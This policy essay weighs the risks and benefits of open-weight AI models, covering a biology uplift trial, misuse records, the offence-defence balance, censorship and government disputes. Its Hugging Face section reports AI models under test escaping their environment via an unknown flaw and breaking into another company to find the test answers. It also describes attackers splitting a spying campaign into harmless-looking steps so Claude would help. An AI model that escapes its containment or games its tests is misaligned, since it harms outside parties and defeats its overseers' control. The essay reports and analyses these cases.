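A model can score well on questions about viruses without helping a beginner to make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

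For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

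So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Given the success rate in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Those with the models also got further in the other tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

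The models were least useful for work that needed precise answers. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner was unlikely to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading how to do it.

Hong and colleagues did not test an open-weight model, but OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The open-weight models of that summer would therefore probably have helped the participants about as much as the closed ones did. But this is an inference from written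 tests, which the trial showed can be poor predictors of success in a laboratory.

If the inference is right, open release had added little to what a beginner could do in biology by mid-2025. That agrees with two earlier studies, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. But today's models are more than a year newer. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. A group with some training would find the work easier, and the models may help a trained biologist more than a beginner, because a biologist can recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

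### Sexual images and fraud

The case that open models have added to harm is strongest for fake sexual images of real people. Before these models existed, people had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Open image models made this easier. A user could fine-tune one to produce images of a particular person, and once he shared the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it on a laptop or even a phone. A closed image service can block at least some such requests, but a user can easily remove the same block from an open model. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk "considerable", citing several real cases with identifiable victims. They also warned that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm the police who investigate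 them.

That judgement dates from 2024 and is based on reported cases rather than a count. A reliable count would be difficult because it would require identifying the model behind each image. The operator of a closed service can mark every image the service produces, but Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that users of an open-weight model can run it without marking or remove marking built into the weights. An investigator who finds thousands of generated images may therefore be unable to tell how many came from open models.

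Open image models have together done a good deal of harm, but withholding the next one might prevent very little, because people who want to make harmful images already have models that can do it. Kapoor and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to stop those models from spreading. They see more promise in acting against models tailored to making such images and against the sites that distribute the images. A new model would still add to the harm if it made the images more convincing or could produce a kind of video that earlier models could not.

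There is less evidence of how much fraud criminals commit with open models, partly because a victim who hears a cloned voice cannot tell which model produced it. Kapoor and colleagues note that email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so existing filters may also stop a flood of machine-written email. Those filters don't screen phone calls that use cloned voices. But neither kind of fraud requires a frontier model. Small open-weight models have been available for years, and they can write a plausible message from a bank. A release like K3 therefore probably adds less to this sort of fraud than to hacking, where criminals benefit from every increase in ability. Better models could still matter for scams in which the criminal has to keep up a conversation with the victim for weeks.

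### Why most recorded misuse involves closed models

The best-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they were testing the organisations' security, and divided the work into steps that looked harmless on their own. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development, though its statement, as quoted by CBS News, doesn't imply that anyone made a weapon.

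Both disclosures show that closed models can contribute to serious misuse, and that a developer's monitoring sometimes catches it late. In the spying campaign, the attackers had broken into some of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. But the disclosures don't show that closed models cause more harm than open ones. If the same group had run an open-weight model from Moonshot or DeepSeek on its own servers, the developer could not have seen the misuse or reported it.

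Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times and open-weight models 400 times, and investigators discover half of the closed cases but only 1% of the open ones. The public record would contain 50 cases for closed models and 4 for open-weight models. It would contain the same numbers if criminals had misused open-weight models only 8 times and investigators had discovered half of those cases. Unless someone can estimate the share of cases that go undetected, nobody can tell from the record which kind of model criminals misuse more.

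Anthropic also chooses what to publish. Reporting misuse that it caught helps the company advertise the monitoring that a closed service makes possible, and it did not sign the July letter from more than 70 firms in defence of open-weight models. The published incidents are not a representative sample, though this is no reason to doubt that they happened.

Researchers can get some indirect information about open models. For example, they can count the altered versions on public sites, but they can't see what people ask those models on their own computers.

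Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest sharing warnings between developers and studying abuse of comparable closed services to infer how criminals use open models. Criminals careful enough to avoid a monitored service won't appear in its logs, so this inference would miss them.

The attackers in the spying campaign used Claude, a closed model, and accepted the risk that its developer would notice them, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model instead. One possible explanation is that Claude was better by enough to justify the risk. If so, the closed models' lead has kept some skilled attackers on systems where a company can detect them, and they will have less reason to stay as that lead shrinks. The marginal risk of future open releases could then rise faster than the record so far suggests.

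### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

No public evidence links an open-weight model to an epidemic or to an attack that shut down a country's essential services. An event on that scale would be hard to miss, even if investigators never identified the model behind it, so the detection bias matters less here than for fraud. Three years without such an event is some evidence against the view that publishing models like Llama 2 would quickly lead to disaster. Özcan and colleagues therefore went slightly too far when they wrote in July 2025 that people should not mistake the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety.

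This is weak evidence, though, because three years without such a catastrophe can rule out very frequent ones but not rare ones. If open models caused them at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. At a rate of one every ten years, which most people would consider intolerable, that chance would be 74%.

The record so far is also better evidence about older models than about newer ones. A group planning a biological attack might need years to prepare it, and open-weight models that can attack a simulated network on their own appeared only in 2026. Even if catastrophes happened at an average rate of one a year, there would be a 78% chance of none in the first three months after K3's release.

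Supporters and critics of open release therefore disagree about who should have to prove what. Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers who warn of a danger to show that open models increase it, which protects useful releases from speculative fears. Özcan and colleagues want the developer to provide credible evidence of safety before release, because nobody can take the model back once the harm is clear. The first approach suits harms like phishing, where mistakes are limited and defenders can learn from them. The second is more persuasive for a pandemic, because conclusive evidence of the danger might come only from the catastrophe itself. But a developer cannot prove that a model will never contribute to a pandemic, so requiring such proof would in effect ban open release. Regulators would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and for biology the best laboratory evidence so far comes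 from one trial with 153 beginners and models from 2025.

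## Does wide access help defenders as much as attackers?

Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. In July 2026, the AI industry split over whether open-weight models shift it towards attackers or defenders.

Twenty-five companies and organisations told American policymakers that open weights help defenders in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They argued that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks because attackers use advanced AI. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because these models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Open weights, they said, let many independent teams look for weaknesses and repair them. They conceded that publishing weights has risks but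 opposed a ban.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement published by the company. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, for example, he fears a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and added that these would work only if China took part.

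The letter's argument about attackers and defenders is about hacking, while Amodei's counterexample is about pandemics, so both could be right.

### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia sells chips that companies use to run open-weight models, and Hugging Face, another signatory, has built its business on hosting them. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

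David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, was not convinced, and said that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This charge does not fit Amodei's statement well, because he opposed the ban that would have helped his company most. Mandatory testing could still favour Anthropic, since a developer that intends to publish its weights would have to prove more to pass.

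Commercial interest doesn't explain every signature either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rivals in closed models, both signed after first abstaining. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). But the number of companies that signed is weak evidence of who is right, since many of them would profit from cheap models whether those models helped attackers or defenders more.

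### What decides the balance in software

Suppose an attacker and a defender both have a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's records software. The attacker can use the flaw the same day. The defender has to write a fix, check that it doesn't crash the software, and get every hospital that runs the software to install it. Who gains more from the model depends on how fast people can find and fix flaws, how many people must act, how much each side must spend, and whether anyone can undo the harm. A hospital can restore deleted records from a backup, for example, but it can't make stolen records secret again.

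*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's computers while defending their own. When a defence counted only if the computer stayed in service, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often attackers broke in and how often defenders succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must always have the advantage. The paper also sets out the usual reasons for expecting attackers to win. They need only one attack to work, and they can keep running a model until one does. Defenders have to stop every attack while keeping their systems running, and repairs take a long time to reach places like hospitals. The researchers acknowledge that their contests had no direct equivalent of these slow repairs.

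A simple model shows how much those delays matter. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good AI models, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of the other. If defenders repair everything they find before attackers can use it, the average number of flaws left for attackers is:

*usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − x)*

With weak AI models (*x* = 0.1), attackers have 9 usable flaws. The number rises to 25 with better models (*x* = 0.5), then falls to 9 with very good ones (*x* = 0.9) and to about 1 at *x* = 0.99. Equal improvements on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described a similar pattern in 2019, in a more general analysis of how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more.

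Now suppose a hospital installs only half of the repairs. The number of flaws attackers can use rises from 9.5 with weak AI models to 49.5 with very good ones, and never falls back. Giving attackers and defenders the same better model therefore makes this hospital less safe.

The assumption that the two sides search independently also matters. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first may leave attackers little to find. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, relies on such a head start in *The Defender's Window*. He writes that OpenAI at first gave only trusted defenders access to its models' hacking abilities, but that other companies have since released open-weight models a few months behind OpenAI's. He still expects AI to make software defence easier in the long run. When he asked an OpenAI product to check his personal website,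 it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and repaired them within an hour. But he owned the site and could approve every change himself, and he has an interest in selling the product.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that defenders who run their own open-weight model pay for hardware, maintenance and checking instead of paying a provider. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more than it saves, because somebody has to investigate them. Such a model may still be valuable for a first look through private code that a company cannot send to anyone else.

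*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would benefit more, at least in the short term. Amodei's tests could not settle the question alone, because they can show before release whether a model can write a working attack, but not how quickly hospitals will fix their software afterwards.

### Hugging Face's investigation

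AI agents carried out the break-in that Hugging Face investigated in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) later found that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could attack software, without the filters it uses for customers. The models could reach only a service that supplied software packages, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it, used the flaw to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

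Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To learn what the agents had done, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent this material to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

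The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attack data, including stolen credentials, never left the company's systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff do the work "without asking anyone's permission", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026).

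The case supports the letter's claim that defenders sometimes need a model nobody else controls. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance for open security tools on 27 July. But Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) goes too far in concluding that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, and it said the alternative would have been a slower analysis. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

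The incident is weaker evidence about what attackers gain from open weights, because the attacking models were closed and running inside the company that made them. It does support the letter's warning that closed systems can fail dangerously, since OpenAI had every control point over these models and they still got out.

Hugging Face's staff also needed to do a fairly modest job, reading and sorting a large log. GLM-5.2 could do this although it trailed the best closed models at hacking. The case therefore supports keeping a competent open-weight model available to defenders, but it doesn't show that they need the weights of every new model that is better at hacking.

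### Would vetted access have served as well?

A developer can also help defenders by relaxing its safeguards for people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes for this in July, but PromptArmor, a security company, noted that Anthropic's covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, thought no leading provider offered investigators a verified way around the safeguards.

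Vetted access has improved since then. Anthropic now has a tier for defensive work that explicitly includes incident response and malware analysis. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and independent researchers can apply. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its newest safeguards block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before. An approved team could probably do Hugging Face's log analysis with a closed model today.

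However, the team would have to be approved before the attack. Brockman advises companies to apply early and practise, which is reasonable advice for a bank but harder to follow for a small hospital with no security staff. Approval also depends on the provider and its government. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a way round Fable's safeguards. A defender who relied on either model could have lost access through no fault of her own. Sending an attacker's data to a provider may also expose passwords and customer records that she has a duty to protect.

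Open weights solve these problems mainly for organisations with enough hardware. A small hospital might find running GLM-5.2 as hard as getting through vetting, and would depend on a security firm either way.

Kelley recommends keeping a tested model on one's own machines as a backup to hosted models, not a replacement. This seems the better lesson to draw from the July incident. Vetted access can give defenders the strongest models while denying them to many attackers, and defenders can fall back on an open-weight model if the provider refuses them. However, attackers can download the open-weight model too.

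### Why pandemics are different

A defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes fix it in an hour, but stopping a new virus takes much longer. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health services have to deliver it to billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as the best case, and describes even that as a task of several years. The United States authorised its first vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but most of the world had to wait longer, and people died before the vaccine reached them.

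Attackers also need fewer resources than defenders. If Amodei's fear is right, a small group with widely available materials could start a pandemic that every government would have to fight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

His argument assumes that the model is good enough to guide the work and that the materials are easy to get. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gives little support to the first assumption, at least for beginners. The second depends partly on policy. If companies that make DNA to order check their customers, someone with an excellent model may still be unable to get the materials. Stockpiled masks and better ventilation, neither of which requires an AI model, would also help against a new virus.

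Wide access helps defenders less in biology than in software. Millions of organisations need to repair their computers, while relatively few laboratories and manufacturers can develop a vaccine. Vetting those few is much easier, and Anthropic has set up an access programme for biology with the US government. Vetting would exclude some legitimate laboratories, particularly in countries that the provider's government distrusts. But if only a small number of defenders can use a dangerous capability, publishing it mainly increases the number of people who could misuse it.

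### How the number of holders changes the risk

Suppose that *N* people can use a model with nobody able to stop them, and that each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it over some period, such as ten years. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

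If *p* is one in a million, the risk is about 1% with ten thousand holders and about 63% with a million. Almost everyone in both groups is harmless, but the larger group is riskier because it is more likely to include someone who isn't.

The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*. They also depend on the unrealistic assumptions that the holders are independent and equally able.

All the holders share the same model, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model doesn't help anyone cause a pandemic and a 10% chance that it helps a great deal, in which case *p* is one in 100,000. The average risk per person is still one in a million, but with a million holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 10%. If the model does help, however, the expected number of catastrophes is ten.

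People with access to a model also differ in their ability to act on its advice. If only one in a hundred has the necessary training and equipment, and the others pose no risk, a million people with access are no more dangerous than the ten thousand who can act on the advice.

| Assumption | Risk with 10,000 holders | Risk with 1 million holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder has an independent chance of one in a million | 1% | 63% |
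| Same average chance, but 90% likely that the model helps nobody | 0.95% | 10% |
| Only one holder in 100 is able to act, with a chance of one in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

Other departures from the simple model raise the risk. A successful attack may inspire imitators, and people who want to do harm are more likely than others to seek out a suitable AI model. A few well-equipped groups could also add more risk than everyone else combined. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%. These groups are also the most capable of stealing a closed model if nobody publishes an open one.

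The formula also shows how much defenders would have to reduce the risk for the letter's argument to hold. A larger group of holders includes more defenders, and their work may lower *p* for everyone. But if access grows from ten thousand people to a million, defenders would have to make each holder a hundred times less likely to succeed to keep the risk at 1%. That may be possible in software, because one repair can protect every computer that receives it. In biology, it would take something like a vaccine that was ready before the attack. For harm that people can repair, such as a brief shutdown of a company's website, the chance of at least one incident matters less than the total damage.

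### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns technology in general rather than AI models, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people never would, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and that no threat of punishment would deter them. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". If each destroyed a city, civilisation could not survive.

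Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

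A weapon that is hard to make can still be catastrophic if it is destructive enough. Bostrom compares a small nuclear bomb that takes five moderately skilled people a year to build with a disease that takes the same effort to make. Most cities might survive if groups could build such bombs, but a single group that made the disease could kill billions. There are real examples of groups that would try, since Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

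Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of such people would help much. He guesses that halving it would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, whereas in the formula above, halving *p* for a million holders cuts the risk from 63% to 39%. The results differ because the formula treats *p* and *N* as known. Bostrom doesn't know whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed could be thousands or just one. Halving the number of such people matters only in the few cases where it was already close to the number needed. By his reasoning, slightly restricting access to a model would also achieve little, but reducing the holders from a million to ten thousand might help a lot.

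He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, which may be long enough to repair a web browser but is far too short to prepare vaccines against an unknown virus. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. This would place the control in the laboratory supply chain and could protect against some biological attacks even if the model were public.

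Bostrom concludes that if a weapon needs only common materials, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. His example is a device that everyone must wear, which sends video and sound for AI to analyse. Critics reply that vaccines or protective equipment might be enough. Bostrom agrees that a vulnerability ends once an affordable defence exists, but he and his critics disagree about whether one would arrive in time.

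*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, argues that totalitarian rule can create people who want to destroy the world, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after persecution in China's Cultural Revolution. A fictional example can make this effect plausible, but it isn't evidence of how common the effect is. Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance, as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. If he is right about surveillance, a government could reduce the number of people with access to a dangerous model but make each of them more likely to misuse it.

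## Can any tool that prevents misuse also be used to suppress opposition?

Surveillance strict enough to catch someone making a virus at home would also catch someone organising a strike. Some opponents of central control think the same is true of every tool that prevents misuse, including the everyday safeguards on a hosted AI model. Their argument has four steps:

1. To prevent misuse, someone must be able to refuse, observe or withdraw a person's use of a model against that person's will.
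2. This power works on whatever its holder calls misuse.
3. The holder can call a challenge to its own position misuse.
4. The holder can therefore use the tool to suppress challenges.

Suppose a dissident uses a hosted model to check her phone for spyware. The provider has a filter that blocks requests about breaking into phones, and logs that record who made them. If the police who planted the spyware can tell the provider what to block and demand the logs, they can use the existing filter and logs to stop her from finding the spyware and to learn that she was looking.

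Because the claim covers any tool that prevents misuse, a single tool that does so without giving anyone the power to suppress opposition would refute it. The claim is also only about what someone who controls such a tool could do, not a prediction that they will do it.

### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) against a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers. Because these models are general-purpose, he thinks they can't be made useless for blackmail, any more than a pen or a computer can. He concludes that the only way to ensure people don't misuse a model is to stop them from using it directly and give them a narrow service instead.

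The company's staff would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. People who wanted power would then try to steal the weights or get senior posts at the company or its regulator. Howard warns that a licensing board with the final say over who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

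Even if the first people to hold a control are honest, it attracts people who want it for reasons other than preventing misuse.

Howard's argument depends heavily on the word "ensure". He reasons that people could train a large model by linking their home computers, so the rules would be effective only if all computers were under surveillance. That follows if the rules must never fail. But a regulator could make misuse harder by covering only the few companies able to train a frontier model, without monitoring home computers.

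Howard also calls attempts to control AI "pointless and ineffective", because weights are easy to copy and thousands of companies could afford the roughly $100 million that a leading model cost in 2023. But a board that couldn't stop anyone is unlikely to be the most powerful group in the world. Howard could reply that the controls would fail against the rich and the unscrupulous but work against everyone else. That fear is reasonable, since a criminal gang can steal a model more easily than a local newspaper can.

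How much power a government needs to enforce a control depends on what is being controlled. States can guard uranium without much threat to anyone's freedom because they don't have to watch the people who use the electricity. Supporters of strict controls on AI chips sometimes cite this example, but chips also run medical research, games and private correspondence, so an inspector looking for dangerous uses would have to look at many harmless ones. Nobody has shown how to detect only the dangerous computations while keeping the rest private. Asking large buyers of chips to identify themselves requires much less power than inspecting what everybody runs, and gives a future government less power to abuse.

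### How censors use the same techniques

The best-documented case for the argument comes from chatbot training. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". Alignment techniques make a model follow the intentions of whoever uses them, so a method that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

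Every such method suppresses or changes some answers, and societies disagree about where free speech ends. Ball and Hackemann therefore count a case as "misuse" only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. They discuss three stages at which a developer can shape a model.

Developers already filter training data to remove duplicates, personal details and unsafe material. One crude method finds pornographic sites by counting "dirty words". Chinese companies use a similar method to filter political content, with lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values", according to a 2024 *Financial Times* article cited by Ball and Hackemann. The Chinese government also influences which training data is available. It blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and the *People's Daily*, the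 Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models.

Censoring the training data is the most expensive form of control, because changing the data means retraining the model. It is also the most thorough, since the model never learns what the censor left out. It can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor them. Researchers have found Western models censoring themselves in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese state's influence on the text available in that language.

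After a model's main training, developers use preference training to teach it which answers to prefer, based on either people's ratings or a written set of principles. Whoever picks the raters or writes the principles can favour a political view. Written principles make this easier, because the developer can edit a document instead of collecting thousands of new ratings.

China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. DeepSeek's models and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and promote the party's positions on subjects such as Taiwan.

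A provider can control the finished service by adding filters or a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These controls are the cheapest and the quickest to change. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

Elon Musk's Grok shows that a private owner can do this without government involvement. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Grok promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and, after an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", praised Hitler. Journalists noticed quickly because the results were so conspicuous. A more careful owner might have made the same kind of change unnoticed.

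These cases show that companies and governments already use each kind of control for political ends, but they are weaker evidence that safety research is responsible. Censors used keyword lists and blocked websites long before chatbots existed, and Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can simply ban a model. Ball and Hackemann also rely partly on press reports and don't measure whether better alignment methods have made censorship more effective. It seems likely that they have, because a more accurate filter can remove criticism of the government while blocking fewer harmless questions, which gives users less reason to complain or look for another model.

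The weaknesses of safeguards on open-weight models also limit censorship. Someone who runs DeepSeek on her own machine can avoid the website's filters and train the model to stop refusing questions, just as a criminal can remove safeguards against misuse. If researchers succeed in making models that resist retraining, a censor could use the same method to make it very hard to retrain a model to discuss censored history.

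Some libertarians therefore regard jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's refusals, as "freedom insurance". Ball and Hackemann compare them to the VPNs that people in repressive countries use to reach blocked websites. But the same jailbreaks also help criminals, and a developer can't block one for criminals without blocking it for everyone else.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, citing suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the help a model without safeguards could give criminals. They recommend that developers disclose their training data and policies, at least to independent auditors. They also want users to learn to recognise manipulation and researchers to write more honestly about how others could misuse their work. ICML's guidelines let many researchers cover the subject with one standard sentence.

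Ball and Hackemann's most useful proposal is a set of tests for censorship and political bias that outsiders can run without the developer's cooperation. Disclosure laws don't help when the government is the censor, but a researcher abroad can still put thousands of questions to a model and compare the answers. Existing tests mostly cover China or a narrow range of topics. Ball and Hackemann also want competition between models, so that someone who discovers censorship in one can switch to another. Competition would do little for users in China, where Western models aren't available and every legal competitor must follow the same rules.

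### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that controls a model may refuse to let a government misuse it. Anthropic did so in 2026, and courts have disagreed about whether the US government's response was retaliation or supply-chain protection.

Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these exclusions unacceptable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

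On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) says the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin, who heard Anthropic's challenge, called the record justifying these measures "slim". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that she set aside one designation in August, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

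In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought its motives irrelevant under the law. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that honestly enforced restrictions it disliked.

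Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

Whether the government was suppressing a critic is therefore still in dispute. But the majority's reading of the law illustrates the second step of the argument. Once a rule covers what someone does to a product regardless of the reason, the government can apply it to a safeguard as well as to sabotage. National Law Review adds that the same reading could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay.

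The case also complicates the argument, because Anthropic's restriction on surveillance would have protected the government's opponents. A company that controls a model can use that control to restrain the powerful too, if it is willing to refuse them and can afford to. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the appeals court noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than 900 billion dollars. A smaller supplier might have given in. The department also had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's refusal couldn't guarantee that nobody would do the work.

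Supporters of the Pentagon worry about Anthropic's power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan properly if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He has a point, because nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can stop an army from spying on citizens might also stop it from defending them. But a rule that allows all lawful uses protects citizens only as much as the law does, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress hasn't legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models.

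### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order forbidding any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was shutting off both models for everyone in order to comply. The order therefore led to both models being withdrawn from the public without the government needing access to users' computers.

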